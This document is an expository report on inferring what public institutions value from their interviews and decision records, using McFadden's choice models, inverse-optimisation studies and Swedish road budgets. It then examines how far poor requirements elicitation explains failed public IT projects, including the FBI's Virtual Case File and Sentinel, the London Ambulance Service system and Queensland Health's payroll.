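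An organisation can be wrong about how it makes decisions. Eliasson and Lundberg (2010), in *Do cost-benefit analyses influence transport investment decisions?*, cite a 1991 study of the Swedish Road Administration. The agency claimed to rank projects by comparing their costs and benefits, but the results of these comparisons had at best a limited connection with what it decided to build.

Some people answer strategically. A head of investigations who expects the new model to eliminate jobs may exaggerate how many cases need a human investigator. Such answers are usually plausible and so hard to detect, so the analyst should ask who would gain if the office believed them. Officials can also be strategic in what they put on file. An officer who expects an audit may record a reason that is acceptable under the manual, regardless of her real one.

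Other answers are unreliable because people don't have to act on them, as when a manager says she would spend another €50,000 a year to prevent wrongful investigations. Economists have measured this "hypothetical bias" by comparing what people say they would pay for something with what they pay when the money is real. John List and Craig Gallet combined 29 experiments in 2001 and found that people overstated their valuations by a factor of about three on average. In 2005 James Murphy and colleagues combined 28 studies and found a median ratio of stated to actual payments of only 1.35, with a few very large exaggerations. The typical error may therefore be modest, but nobody can tell in advance which answers will be extreme.

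Those experiments mostly concerned people spending their own money. Something similar happened when Swedish planners asked regional rail offices for their most important projects without requiring them to show value for money. According to Eliasson and Lundberg, the offices sent in a list that would have cost three to four times the expected budget. The planners then asked for cheaper ways to solve the same problems, and one planner thought the smaller projects offered almost the same benefits at a much lower cost.

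Hypothetical questions predict real decisions better when they closely resemble them. Some Swiss municipalities used to hold referendums on whether individual immigrants should become citizens, and gave voters a short description of each applicant. Jens Hainmueller, Dominik Hangartner and Teppei Yamamoto (2015) later surveyed people from the same population, showing them pairs of invented applicants. The estimated effects of characteristics such as country of origin were, on average, within about two percentage points of their effects in the real votes. An analyst in the benefits office would probably learn more by showing officers two realistic applications than by asking how much they value accuracy.

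People may also have no settled preference until someone asks, like Lindblom's car buyer, and the wording of the question can then influence the preference they form. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered students pairs of bets, one with a good chance of a small prize and one with a small chance of a large prize. Of 173 students, 127 put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one. The students answered both questions honestly, but an analyst who had asked only for choices, or only for prices, would have reported a clear preference.

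### Freeway routes in California

In the 1960s, California's Division of Highways faced complaints that it built freeways without regard for the places they crossed. In *The Highway Administrator Looks at Values*, two Division officials, Legarra and Lammers, denied that highway engineers were insensitive to community values but accepted that there was room for improvement. In *Socioeconomic Factors and the Highway Decision Process*, their colleague Frankland listed issues that had arisen in choosing routes, including parks, historical value, noise, jobs and the number of people displaced. The list does not show how many displaced households the Division would accept to save a million dollars.

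The economist Daniel McFadden tried to infer trade-offs of this kind from the routes the Division had selected. He set out the theory in 1975 and applied it in *The Revealed Preferences of a Government Bureaucracy* (McFadden, 1976). He looked for an implicit rule that the Division behaved *as if* it were following. The Division didn't need to have one set of aims for such a rule to fit. Engineers, accountants and politicians could have bargained over each route, and the results might still have fitted a rule that none of them would have written down.

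McFadden tested three things:

- what form of cost-benefit reasoning the Division used
- how it implicitly valued indirect benefits and costs
- whether political factors influenced the routes

The work grew partly out of a problem that Phoebe Cottingham had in analysing decisions about highway routes. In his survey of such methods, McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, recalls writing a computer program in 1965 to estimate the model. It gives the probability that a decision maker will choose option i from a set of options:

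P(i) = exp(b·x_i) / Σ_j exp(b·x_j)

Here x_i is a list of facts about option i, and b is a list of weights, one for each fact. Multiplying each fact by its weight and adding the results gives the option's score, b·x_i. The formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. An option with a higher score is more likely to be chosen, but not certain to be, because the decision maker may respond to things the analyst hasn't recorded.

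Suppose an officer in the benefits office picks one application to check first. The analyst records how much money is at stake and whether an earlier system had flagged the claimant, and estimates weights of 0.5 for every €100 and 1.0 for a previous flag. Three applications are waiting:

| Application | Money at stake | Previous flag | Score | Chance that the officer picks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
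| A | €400 | No | 2.0 | 21% |
| B | €200 | Yes | 2.0 | 21% |
| C | €600 | No | 3.0 | 58% |

Applications A and B have the same score, so the flag carries the same weight as €200. The officer may never have thought of the flag in euros and might be surprised by the figure.

A computer estimates the weights by searching for the values that make the officer's actual choices most probable. The ratio between weights is easier to interpret than their size. If both weights were half as large, a flag would still be worth €200, but the officer would pick application C only 45% of the time. Smaller weights indicate that the officer's choices depend more on things missing from the data.

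The formula also has a weakness that McFadden discusses, called independence from irrelevant alternatives. Suppose an agency is equally likely to choose a coastal route or a valley route, and its engineers then propose a second valley route one street away from the first. The formula gives each of the three routes a probability of one third, so the coastal route's probability falls from one half even though the new option is nearly identical to the existing valley route. Someone applying the formula to benefit claims should watch for near-duplicates, such as two applications from the same household.

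In principle, an analyst can easily test for political influence by adding a political fact about each option to the model and checking whether its weight differs clearly from zero. In the benefits office, this fact might be whether a councillor had complained about fraud in the claimant's district. An officer probably would not volunteer in an interview that such complaints affected her choices.

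### What road budgets imply in Sweden and Norway

Eliasson and Lundberg studied Sweden's transport plan for 2010–2021, for which analysts had calculated the costs and benefits of 479 road and rail projects. They ranked the projects by net benefit per krona invested, where 0 means that the benefits only just cover the costs. The average for all 479 was 0.41.

| Decision | Projects | Average net benefit per krona |
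|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the government at the outset | 90 | 0.45 |
| Added by the transport agencies and regions | 152 | 0.91 |
| Added in case the budget grew by about 15% | 74 | 0.21 |
| Left out | 163 | 0.01 |

The government's choices were barely better on this measure than a random selection, while the planners' choices were much better. Under the simplest formula that Eliasson and Lundberg fitted, the agencies had about a 24% chance of adding a national project with a score of 0 and a 43% chance of adding one with a score of 1. The government had about a 25% chance of adding a project with a score of 0 and a 21% chance of adding one with a score of 1, a difference that could easily be due to luck.

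They then split the benefits into types to estimate what the planners valued. Relative to the official values, planners gave benefits to freight about twice as much weight as benefits to travellers, and gave road safety no detectable weight. Safety was the largest benefit in 12 of the 20 best-scoring projects that the planners left out. These choices are hard to reconcile with guidelines that valued a life at 22.3 million kronor, and a list of official priorities would not have revealed the mismatch.

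Interviews helped to explain the pattern. Planners said they had favoured freight corridors, which fits the weight given to freight. Many of the government's choices were unfinished projects from the previous plan or were ready to start during an economic downturn, which makes them look less careless. Eliasson and Lundberg suggest that ministers may have sincerely wanted better value but been unwilling to break earlier promises.

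The Norwegian evidence is weaker. Fridstrom and Elvik (1997), in *The Barely Revealed Preference behind Road Investment Priorities*, examined how regional road officials ranked their projects. Costs and benefits had only a marginal effect, with costs counting for more, and the models explained only a small share of the rankings. An analyst who recovered weights like these from the benefits office's files would still not know most of what the officers cared about.

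A later paper, *Does Benefit-Cost Efficiency Influence Transport Investment Decisions?* (Eliasson, Börjesson and colleagues, 2015), compared the two countries and found that both governments tended to favour investments in regions where they had strong electoral support. *Political Preferences and Transport Infrastructure* (Fajgelbaum, Gaubert and colleagues, 2023) compared California's planned high-speed rail network with alternative designs and inferred that its planners had a strong preference for political support. But Californians had to approve the project in a referendum, so even planners who cared only about transport might have moved the line to win votes.

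### Finding the objective that makes a decision best

McFadden's formula predicts how often someone will choose each option. Inverse optimisation finds an objective that would make the observed decision the best one available. Ordinary optimisation starts with an objective and some constraints and calculates the best decision. *Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021) describes the reverse process, which starts with the decision and infers the objective or the constraints.

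Suppose the benefits office had three possible plans for last month and chose 100 checks:

| Plan | Errors missed | Days of delay, added up across households |
|---|---|---|
| 50 checks | 30 | 100 |
| 100 checks | 18 | 220 |
| 150 checks | 12 | 400 |

Going from 50 checks to 100 avoided 12 errors and added 120 days of delay, or 10 days per error. Going on to 150 would have avoided 6 more errors and added another 180 days, or 30 days per error. The office's plan of 100 checks was therefore the best of the three if it considered avoiding an error worth between 10 and 30 days of delay. Further decisions can narrow this range.

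The ranges may also conflict. If this month's decision implies that an error is worth at least 40 days, no single value fits both months' decisions. Early methods required an objective under which every observed decision was the best one. As Chan and colleagues explain, newer methods look for the objective that comes closest to this, because real decisions are inconsistent and the data have errors.

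Dixit, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran an unusually direct test of whether an objective inferred from past decisions matches what staff recognise. In *Uncovering expert objectives in production planning via inverse optimization*, they studied a plant owned by the chemical manufacturer Dow, where planners decide how long to make each of eight products before switching to the next. They first interviewed a planner, who could easily name things that planners might care about but could not say how much weight each carried. The researchers turned these into seven possible aims, such as low storage costs, stocks within set limits, production cycles of a steady length and few gaps in production. They then estimated the weights from 50 past plans and tested the predictions on another 20.

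Storage cost was the only aim with a known price, but a model that minimised it alone predicted much lower stocks than the planners kept. In the full model, its weight was zero. The planners seemed to care mostly about avoiding shortages and keeping cycles steady. Dixit and colleagues then showed an expert planner 11 interpretations of the weights, and the planner agreed with nine. These included that planners never calculate storage costs directly and that they would rather have too much stock than too little.

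In one of the two mistakes, the weights implied that planners balanced gaps in production against stock levels, but the expert said they almost never left the plant idle deliberately. The old plans contained a few short gaps, perhaps for reasons outside the model, and the program had treated them as choices. Without the interview, the researchers would have reported a trade-off that the planners didn't make. However, they interviewed only one expert, who might have agreed too readily with plausible conclusions.

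Smith and Boutilier (2024) also applied the idea to public policy in *Gap-gradient methods for solving generalized mixed integer inverse optimization*. They compared two maps of Iowa's congressional districts, one that the state rejected and one that it later accepted, on three aims: equal populations, compact districts and a small "efficiency gap", which measures how unequally a map wastes the two parties' votes. Equal populations carried by far the most weight in both maps. The accepted map had a 16% smaller population imbalance but a 372% larger efficiency gap.

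Smith and Boutilier argue that this kind of evidence could help courts decide whether a map unfairly favours a party. The evidence shows what the state gave up to make district populations slightly more equal. But the Constitution requires equal populations, so a legislator who cared only about the law and one who wanted a partisan advantage could both have voted for the accepted map.

In "(Machine) Learning What Policies Value" (2022), Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight studied a programme more like the benefits office, Mexico's anti-poverty programme PROGRESA. A programme may put one household ahead of another because the household would benefit more or because policymakers care about it more. To separate the two, the researchers estimated how much different households gained. They concluded that PROGRESA gave less weight to the welfare of indigenous households, even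 though it gave those households priority. Indigenous households gained more than others, so they would have had even higher priority if the programme had valued everyone's gains equally.

That conclusion concerns the values that fit the policy, which may differ from what its designers intended. The researchers estimated the gains from data the programme generated, so its designers could not have known those gains when they wrote the rules.

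### Separating aims from beliefs and constraints

The range of 10 to 30 days in the benefits office depends on assumptions about what the director knew and could do. If she believed that extra checks would catch twice as many errors as they really do, her choice of 100 checks would imply that an error was worth between 5 and 15 days. If instead she had only enough officers for 100 checks, she could not have chosen the plan with 150, so her choice shows only that an error was worth at least 10 days.

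Collecting more of the same decisions may not make an institution's aims clearer. "Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents" (2018), by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, is about AI systems that learn people's goals by watching them. It proves that any pattern of behaviour fits many combinations of a goal and a way of pursuing it. A person who pursues one goal well might act exactly like a person who pursues a different goal badly. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because some very simple explanations are absurd, such as that people want exactly whatever they do, or that they always do the opposite of what they want.

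Inverse optimisation uses past decisions to estimate how much weight an organisation gives each aim, but the records alone cannot rule out that every weight is zero. In that case all decisions would be equally good, so any set of records would fit perfectly. Researchers usually exclude this answer with an extra rule. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that observers always need some assumptions about people's goals or rationality that they cannot get from behaviour alone. In a benefits office, one such assumption might be that officers don't want to delay honest claimants. Support for it would have to come from outside the files, such as from interviews or the law.

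Mistaken or unusual beliefs may explain some of the results about roads. *Ranking of Regional Road Investment in Norway. Does Socioeconomic Analysis Matter?* reports that the ratio of benefits to costs helped explain the rankings in only four of 15 regions. A survey for the same study gave reason to doubt that the regional agencies understood the principles of cost-benefit analysis. The agencies might have wanted good value for money but failed to recognise it.

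Officials may also have good reasons to disbelieve the numbers. Eliasson and Lundberg describe a project in Stockholm whose net benefit per krona rose from −0.4 to 14 when analysts replaced a traffic model that handled congestion badly. A planner who knew the city might have supported the project all along, and an economist using the first figure would have concluded that the planner didn't care about value. The double weight on freight is also ambiguous. The official calculations usually left out the costs of unexpected delays to goods, so planners may have thought freight benefits were larger than calculated.

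When Dixit and colleagues let the weights differ between products, some products seemed more important than others. But they note that a large weight on avoiding a shortage could also mean that planners were correcting company forecasts that were regularly too low for that product.

In "Behaviour and the Concept of Preference" (1973), the economist Amartya Sen criticised the whole approach of inferring preferences from choices. He thought economists exaggerated the difficulty of learning people's preferences by talking to them and underestimated the difficulty of inferring them from behaviour. People often act from courtesy, duty or respect for a rule. In a later example, a guest takes an apple from a full bowl but politely declines the last one. An observer who saw only these choices might conclude that the guest's desire for an apple depends on how many others are in the bowl.

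Sen's criticism applies strongly to public servants because their jobs require them to follow rules they didn't choose. An officer who never checks her neighbours' applications, to avoid a conflict of interest, probably still wants them to be correct. If the analyst treats her choices as preferences, the model may learn not to check any applications from her street.

Interviews can reveal reasons that are not apparent from decisions alone. For *Some Norwegian Politicians' Use of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Nyborg (1998) asked members of the Norwegian Parliament how they had used cost-benefit results for a road plan. Most found the results useful for picking out projects that needed closer political attention, but few seemed to rank projects by them, so someone who saw only the politicians' rankings could easily have concluded that they ignored the analysis. Politicians on the left were the most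 sceptical. Nyborg thought the answers were consistent with politicians rationally pursuing different ideas of what is good for society.

### Missing cases and conduct nobody wants to repeat

Case files give a selective picture of what an office could have done. The benefits office finds errors mainly by checking applications. If officers seldom check pensioners' applications, the files will record few errors by pensioners, even if pensioners make many. The files also contain nothing about families who never applied.

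How records are selected can also distort the weights. McFadden explains that the standard method generally gives wrong estimates when researchers select cases by their outcome, and describes how to correct this by reweighting the sample. If the benefits office kept every file that an officer had checked and one in ten of the unchecked files, an analyst could make this correction. If the office deleted all the unchecked files, the analyst would have nothing to compare with the checked ones.

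Some options never reach a formal decision. Eliasson and Lundberg found no sign that planners avoided expensive projects, but several very large railway schemes were missing from their data, mainly because any one of them would have used up the entire budget or more. Planners also often considered only one solution to each problem, so they could select a poor project because it had no alternative. Their choice would then be evidence of how much they wanted to solve the problem, but not of their opinion of the solution.

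Even a complete and accurate record of past decisions may describe conduct that an institution wants to abandon. Research published by California's transport department, Caltrans, on the history of the state's freeways found that planners often routed them through neighbourhoods of colour, displacing many residents and dividing communities. An analyst who accurately inferred from those routes how planners weighed their aims, and built the same weights into a planning model, would have continued the practice.

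*Outperformance Inverse Optimization* (Kitaoka, 2026) addresses a milder form of the problem. When past decisions were poor, existing methods find compromise weights that partly reproduce the mistakes. Kitaoka's method instead looks for weights that lead to decisions at least as good as the old ones on every measure. In five experiments, it improved on the usual approach in 14 of 15 comparisons. The benefits office could use it to look for a plan that would miss no more errors and cause no more delay than last year's. But someone must first list the measures and say whether higher or lower is better for each, so the method cannot correct a harm that nobody thought to measure.

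### When words and files disagree

A statement should take precedence over past conduct when it records a legal duty or a decision by someone with the authority to make it, such as a newly elected council. Past decisions can then show how far the institution has to change, but they should not be treated as its aims.

Conduct deserves more weight than a statement when the statement is vague or had no consequences for the speaker, and when staff have made the same choice many times despite having real alternatives. A manager may say that all errors matter equally. If officers have let small errors in claimants' favour pass for ten years, in quiet months as well as busy ones, the analyst should doubt the manager's account and ask the officers why. They may have a good reason, such as the cost of recovering €15.

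Comparing quiet and busy months is an easy way to tell an aim from a constraint, such as a shortage of time that makes some officers skim long applications. If officers skim them in quiet months too, they may believe that long applications are less risky. To test whether this belief explains their choices, the analyst can ask them to estimate the error rate for long applications, check a random sample and show them the result. Officers who then change their practice were probably acting on a mistaken belief. If they don't change it, the analyst has to look for another aim or constraint.

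The order in which the analyst uses the two kinds of evidence also matters. At Dow, a first interview supplied the possible aims, the old plans then supplied the weights, and a second interview exposed the errors. An analyst who starts with the files can easily overlook an aim that nobody recorded. One who uses only interviews will probably get a list of aims without learning how staff trade one for another.

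In the benefits office, the analyst would go back to the officers with the finding that a previous flag counts for as much as €200. Suppose they explain that claimants with a flag have often had debts before, and they want to prevent another debt. The legal adviser then discovers that a third of the flags came from a rule that the office dropped after complaints of discrimination, and that the officers could not tell those flags from the others. Even though the officers described their aim honestly and the files recorded their choices correctly, the director would still have to decide what a flag should count for from now on.

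## How far did poor elicitation cause large public IT projects to fail?

The benefits office's analyst found the tainted flags before the model was built, so the director could correct the mistake fairly cheaply. Many public bodies have discovered what they needed only after paying for a system that didn't provide it. Auditors of such projects often list unclear or changing requirements among the causes, along with many others. None of the projects below used machine learning.

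### The FBI's Virtual Case File

In 2001, FBI agents still kept their official case records on paper. *How the FBI blew $1 billion on an efficiency project* (Lerner, 2026) reports that their computer system was so awkward that many agents avoided it or left it to junior staff. In June that year, the FBI hired Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) to improve its software as part of a modernisation programme called Trilogy.

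The FBI first planned to replace five existing applications. According to the main audit of the programme, the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Management of the Trilogy Information Technology Modernization* (2005), the FBI's IT managers had assumed that replacing these five would help agents and analysts most. One project manager told the auditors that nobody had objectively evaluated what the FBI needed.

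After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the FBI decided it needed an entirely new case management system. From January to June 2002 it held Joint Application Development workshops with its staff and contractors. The participants rejected the plan to replace the five applications separately and proposed the Virtual Case File, a single electronic process in which agents would enter information about a case once and everyone would work from the same file. The workshops succeeded in correcting a bad assumption before SAIC had built much.

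The requirements filled more than 800 pages, and by November 2002 FBI officials thought they were good enough to build from. Over the next year the FBI made more than 400 requests to change them. Even a new label on a button needed a formal request, so this number doesn't measure how many important needs the workshops had missed. Another project manager estimated that the scope had grown by about 80%, but that figure covered all of Trilogy, including its computers and networks. Some of the growth came from events that no interviewer could have predicted, such as the September 11 attacks and the security review after the FBI discovered that one of its agents, Robert Hanssen, was a spy.

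The FBI and a software company disagreed about whether the requirements had changed. Congressional investigators interviewed both for the House Appropriations Committee's *Federal Bureau of Investigation's Implementation of Virtual Case File* (2005). Company representatives complained that FBI staff kept "tinkering" with the requirements, while FBI officials said they had only provided "useful clarifications". Both descriptions could be fair. If a specification includes a staff directory and the FBI then asks to search it by job title, the request may be a new requirement or an obvious part of the old one.

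SAIC delivered the first version in December 2003. The FBI refused to accept it and sent SAIC a list of 17 deficiencies. The government office that managed the contract divided these into 65 issues and ruled that 20 were changes to the requirements and the rest were faults for SAIC to fix. By that count, less than a third of the issues arose because the FBI had not asked properly for what it wanted. But the office was acting for the FBI, so it was hardly neutral. FBI officials had also declined to write acceptance criteria, an attitude one official summed up as "I'll know it when I see it," so the office had none to apply.

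In March 2004, FBI staff wrote several imaginary investigations and followed them through the software, from opening the case to closing it. They found about 400 problems. Staff could have talked through the same cases in the 2002 workshops, when changes were much cheaper, although some problems would have appeared only in working software. They did not give SAIC the list, because they didn't want it to think these were the only problems left. SAIC estimated that it needed another $56.5 million to finish the first version, of which only $4.7 million was for changes, and the FBI refused to pay.

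Instead, the FBI spent about $17 million on a trial of one small part, electronic document approval. This time both sides reviewed the requirements carefully and then changed them little. SAIC delivered everything the FBI had asked for, but about 70% of users saw more deficiencies than benefits. Universal Credit's software had also met its specification and still failed people who depended on it.

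The FBI ended the project in March 2005. Its cost is usually given as $170 million, although the FBI estimated that about $50 million of its spending went on hardware and services it could reuse.

### The case against blaming the requirements

In January 2004, the FBI's acting chief technology officer asked engineering contractors to review the design. They found 37 basic flaws. For example, one server's backup sat directly beneath it, so a can of soda spilled on the server could have disabled both. The contractors thought the FBI had relied too much on what the system should achieve for its users and too little on engineering. Agents in a workshop could have said they must never lose a case file, but an engineer would still have had to decide where to put the servers.

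A committee of independent experts also reviewed the project before the FBI abandoned it. The National Research Council's *A Review of the FBI's Trilogy Information Technology Modernization Program* (2004) praised the appointment of an experienced agent as programme manager and credited him with basing the design on users' needs. The committee was more worried about the plan to switch the whole bureau to the new system at once. The FBI had also set aside less than 10% of the schedule for testing, when a common rule of thumb is 35% to 50%. But the committee had seen only a mock-up of the software, so it may have overrated how well the design served users.

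The committee did find one large gap in the requirements. Design work had begun before the FBI took on a broader intelligence mission, and nobody had added that mission's requirements. The committee disagreed with senior officials, who repeatedly told it that "investigation and intelligence are the same thing". An intelligence analyst may want to keep an untrustworthy report for context, whereas an investigator building a criminal case may want to get rid of it quickly. Interviews could have revealed this conflict, but the committee thought only senior managers could settle such trade-offs.

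Those managers were replaced often. Between November 2001 and the 2005 audit, 15 people held key IT posts on Trilogy, including five permanent or acting chief information officers. One official told the congressional investigators that some requirements changed whenever senior management changed. The FBI was also redesigning its working practices during the workshops, so participants had to describe what they needed for jobs that were about to change. The contract made matters worse because it required only SAIC's best effort and set no penalties for missed milestones.

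Glenn A. Fine, the Justice Department's inspector general, told the Senate that the FBI, the department, the contracting office and the contractors shared responsibility, with the largest share going to the FBI (*Statement of Glenn A. Fine*). His office recommended that the FBI freeze the critical requirements before signing another contract. The National Research Council committee had concluded almost the opposite. It thought that even very experienced developers could not foresee every requirement in detail, and that the FBI should expect to learn more as users tried the system.

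### Sentinel

The FBI's next attempt tested both pieces of advice. In March 2006 it hired Lockheed Martin to build Sentinel, which it expected to finish by December 2009 for $425 million. The specification contained 1,129 requirements, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Interim Report on the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Implementation of the Sentinel* (2012). The congressional investigators reported that the FBI had started from the results of the 2002 workshops and the lessons of the failed trial. Managers also demanded far more paperwork than before, and the first of four phases produced more than 20,000 pages.

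When agents and analysts tested part of the second phase in 2009, their feedback was overwhelmingly negative, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Status of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Implementation of the Sentinel Project* (2011). Lerner writes that the software had no autosave and could delete hours of a user's work. Lockheed Martin could have predicted that agents would object to this without interviewing them. After an independent assessment projected another six years of work and $351 million in costs, the FBI took over the development in 2010.

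The new team worked in two-week cycles and regularly showed executives working software. It divided the work into 670 "user stories", each a short description of something a user needs to do. But it kept the old specification. An audit quoted in Campaign4Change's *Lifting the lid on Agile development within a public sector IT project* (2012) found that the FBI had mapped the stories to each of the written requirements.

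Sentinel's specification changed considerably. Between February 2009 and December 2011, FBI executives approved 90 additions, 172 deletions and 119 modifications. Many of the deleted requirements were not mistakes. For example, 44 of them moved to other FBI systems. But one deleted requirement shows how a sensible request can become a bad requirement. The National Research Council committee had criticised the Virtual Case File because it notified only a case's owner about new documents, so everyone else had to keep checking. Sentinel's original specification required a notification whenever information in a case changed. The FBI later dropped this requirement because it would have sent people too many messages and slowed the system down.

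Sentinel went into use across the FBI in July 2012. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Status of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Sentinel Program* (2014) surveyed its users and received 1,150 responses. Most respondents thought Sentinel had improved the FBI's work overall. But only 42% of those who used its search function said they often got the results they needed, and most of the special agents said Sentinel had made them less productive. They now had to index their own documents, a job that support staff had often done for them. By then, the total budget had reached $551.4 million, including two years of operation and some new features.

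Of these cases, Sentinel comes closest to an experiment. The FBI tried twice to meet broadly the same requirements, first through Lockheed Martin and then with its own team, and only the second attempt produced a complete system. Poor requirements therefore cannot fully explain the first failure. But the comparison is far from controlled, because the second team inherited Lockheed Martin's work and had years of earlier mistakes to learn from, and the FBI deleted or modified about a quarter of the original requirements.

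It is also unclear how much of the second team's success came from asking users what they wanted. Lerner gives much of the credit to direct contact with them. But Route Fifty's *Report cites FBI's 'weaknesses' on Agile development* (2011) describes an outside review, a few months after the change, in which reviewers heard comparatively little discussion of user involvement. The team may have consulted users more later. In October 2011 it asked 743 people to try the system, which went down twice because the FBI didn't have enough hardware.

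### The crews who were missing from the London plan

On 26 October 1992, the London Ambulance Service began to rely on a computer system that was supposed to choose and send ambulances with little human help. The system soon lost track of vehicles, sent two ambulances to some patients and left others waiting for hours. The contract cost about £1.1 million. The service had already abandoned an earlier system after spending £7.5 million on it.

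An official inquiry led by Don Page reported in February 1993 that a contract analyst had done most of the work on the requirements with the service's systems manager, and that ambulance crews had taken very little part, although managers had invited their union representatives. The specification was detailed and precise, but the design would work only if the computer had almost perfect information about where each ambulance was and what its crew was doing.

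Crews had to supply some of this information by pressing buttons in a set order. Under pressure they sometimes pressed the wrong ones, or took a different vehicle from the one the computer had assigned. Radio problems also stopped some messages from getting through. As its information became less accurate, the computer sent the wrong ambulance more often, and staff had to deal with more error messages and repeat calls. In Zave and Jackson's terms, the specification depended on a false domain assumption, which an analyst might well have noticed after a few shifts in an ambulance.

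The inquiry also blamed an impossible timetable, incomplete testing, a small supplier without relevant experience, and years of distrust between managers and staff. The distrust makes the elicitation failure harder to judge, because crews who did not trust the project might have stayed away from any workshop. On 4 November the system stopped working altogether for an unrelated reason. A programmer had accidentally left in code that used up a little of the server's memory every time an ambulance went out.

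### A standard record for English hospitals

The British government launched the National Programme for IT in 2002 to give every patient in England an electronic care record. The Department of Health signed large regional contracts with a few suppliers to install standard systems in hospitals. In 2011 the National Audit Office, which audits central government, put the programme's expected total cost at £11.4 billion. It concluded that the £2.7 billion already spent on care records systems had not been value for money. Later that year the government announced that it would dismantle the programme.

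Hospitals kept records in different ways, and many already had systems that their staff knew. The Department of Health nevertheless chose suppliers for them and expected the hospitals to adapt. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee warned in 2007 that the department still had much to do to win over NHS staff, especially clinicians. In 2011 the committee concluded that the department could have avoided some of the waste by consulting health professionals at the start.

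Earlier consultation would probably have revealed that hospitals wanted different things, but it might not have saved the programme. The department wanted uniform records that it could introduce quickly across the country, while hospitals wanted software that suited their own work. Both aims were reasonable, and ministers would still have had to choose between them or pay for a compromise. The official reports also describe late software, weak oversight and difficult contracts. Two of the four main regional suppliers, Accenture and Fujitsu, left before the work was finished.

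### The pay rules in Queensland

In March 2010, Queensland Health, which ran the Australian state's public hospitals, introduced a new payroll system. The department had around 78,000 staff, and the state's auditor-general counted more than 24,000 combinations of pay rules and allowances. Many employees received too little pay, too much or none. The original fixed price for the payroll work was about A$6 million. A later estimate put the total cost at A$1.2 billion over eight years, although that includes running the payroll as well as repairing it.

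A commission of inquiry led by Richard Chesterman, a retired judge, found in 2013 that the state and its contractor, IBM, had rushed the early work of establishing what the payroll had to do. Missing requirements then emerged throughout the project, and the two sides argued about whether IBM had agreed to meet them. Most of these requirements were matters of fact, unlike the FBI's conflict over intelligence. Each pay rule was written in an agreement or a manual, or known to a payroll clerk, and an analyst with enough time could have collected and tested them.

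The project also had problems other than a lack of information. Testers found serious defects before the launch, and officials responded partly by reclassifying some of them as less severe so that the project could proceed. Chesterman mainly blamed unwarranted urgency and a lack of diligence by state officials. Queensland Health also moved payroll work from local offices to central teams around the time of the launch, so hospital managers could no longer turn to the clerks who knew their staff.

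Québec's auditor general described a similar case in February 2025, estimating that a digital programme at the province's vehicle licensing and insurance agency would cost at least C$1.1 billion, about C$500 million more than planned. When the new system opened in 2023, people queued outside the agency's offices. The auditors found that managers had launched it despite incomplete testing and unresolved problems. More interviews with motorists would not have helped much if managers were prepared to launch a system they had reason to think was not ready.

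### Why audits can mislead about causes

Almost all of these reports were written after a project was in serious trouble. Suppose a government runs 100 IT projects, 80 with unclear requirements and 20 with clear ones, and half of each group fails. Unclear requirements make no difference to the failure rate, but auditors who examine only the 50 failures will find unclear requirements in 40 of them, or 80%. They would find the same percentage if they examined the 50 successful projects.

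Some evidence suggests that projects are often finished despite changing requirements. Changing needs troubled many of the finished Swedish projects that Palomares and colleagues studied, and Sentinel went into use after hundreds of changes to its specification. If managers had cancelled any of these projects, an auditor could easily have listed "changing requirements" as a cause.

Knowing how a project ended can also influence what reviewers notice. In early 2004 the National Research Council committee thought the Virtual Case File could serve agents well, and credited its manager's attention to their needs. A year later, after the project had stalled, the inspector general's auditors put poorly defined requirements first in their list of causes. The auditors had more information, including the FBI's rejection of the software, but they might have described the same requirements more kindly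 if SAIC had delivered a working system.

Auditors also tend to find the kinds of problem they look for. In *Sentinel, or the case of the high price of technical delivery risk*, a critique of the oversight of both FBI projects, Lerner (2026) counts the inspector general's recommendations on Sentinel and lists seven reports that dealt with timelines and requirements but only two that dealt with user involvement. At least 18 oversight bodies took part in one or both projects, and most of their members were not software specialists. Lerner argues that their demands for detailed plans made matters worse. That is plausible for Sentinel, but Lerner favours a particular way of developing software and already knew the outcome when making the argument.

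The people auditors interview have their own reasons to blame requirements. A contractor would rather say that the customer kept changing its mind than that the software was bad. For the customer, "unclear requirements" can be a polite way to describe a dispute between two departments or a minister's refusal to choose. The phrase suggests that a longer document would solve the problem, but the FBI's 800 pages of requirements did not settle whether its system should serve intelligence analysts as well as investigators.

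Auditors can make a stronger case when they trace a specific consequence to a specific omission. The London inquiry could link the lost ambulances to the crews' buttons, but it is much harder to link a project's failure to "poorly defined requirements" in general.

### Surveys and failure statistics

Surveys can include projects that succeeded. Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering (NaPiRE) is a series of international surveys of companies. In the round that Daniel Méndez Fernández, Stefan Wagner and colleagues published in 2017, respondents from 228 companies in ten countries picked their worst problems from a list. The most common choice was incomplete or hidden requirements (48%), followed by poor communication with the customer (41%). A third chose requirements that kept changing.

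Fewer than half of the respondents who chose hidden requirements as a problem said that these had made a project fail. So the problem is common, but people often work around it. The survey may still exaggerate its importance, because people asked about requirements are more inclined to blame them, and the researchers did not check the answers against project records. Most respondents also worked outside government.

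The most famous failure statistics come from the Standish Group, an American research firm. Its first *CHAOS* report, in 1994, classified 16% of software projects as successes and 31% as cancelled. The rest were "challenged", meaning late, over budget or missing some planned features. Respondents most often blamed cancellations on incomplete requirements (13% of answers), just ahead of a lack of user involvement. Consultants have quoted these figures for decades as proof that projects fail because nobody asks users what they need.

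The Standish Group's figures are weak evidence that poor elicitation causes IT projects to fail. Magne Jørgensen and Kjetil Moløkken-Østvold pointed out in 2006 that the average cost overrun in Standish's report, 189%, was far higher than the roughly 30% in other surveys. Standish had not properly explained how it chose its projects, and the two researchers suspected it had asked for stories of failure. The report's explanations for failure were the opinions of IT managers, who might rather blame vague users than their own staff.

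Laurenz Eveleens and Chris Verhoef criticised Standish's definition of success in 2010, after applying it to forecasts from more than 1,200 real projects. Standish compared each project with its first estimates of cost, time and features. An organisation could therefore look successful by inflating its budgets, while one with honest estimates would exceed about half of them. A project also scores worse under this definition if it changes its features after learning what its users need. The FBI made Sentinel more useful by dropping notifications that would have flooded its users, but this also moved the system further from the features the FBI had first promised.

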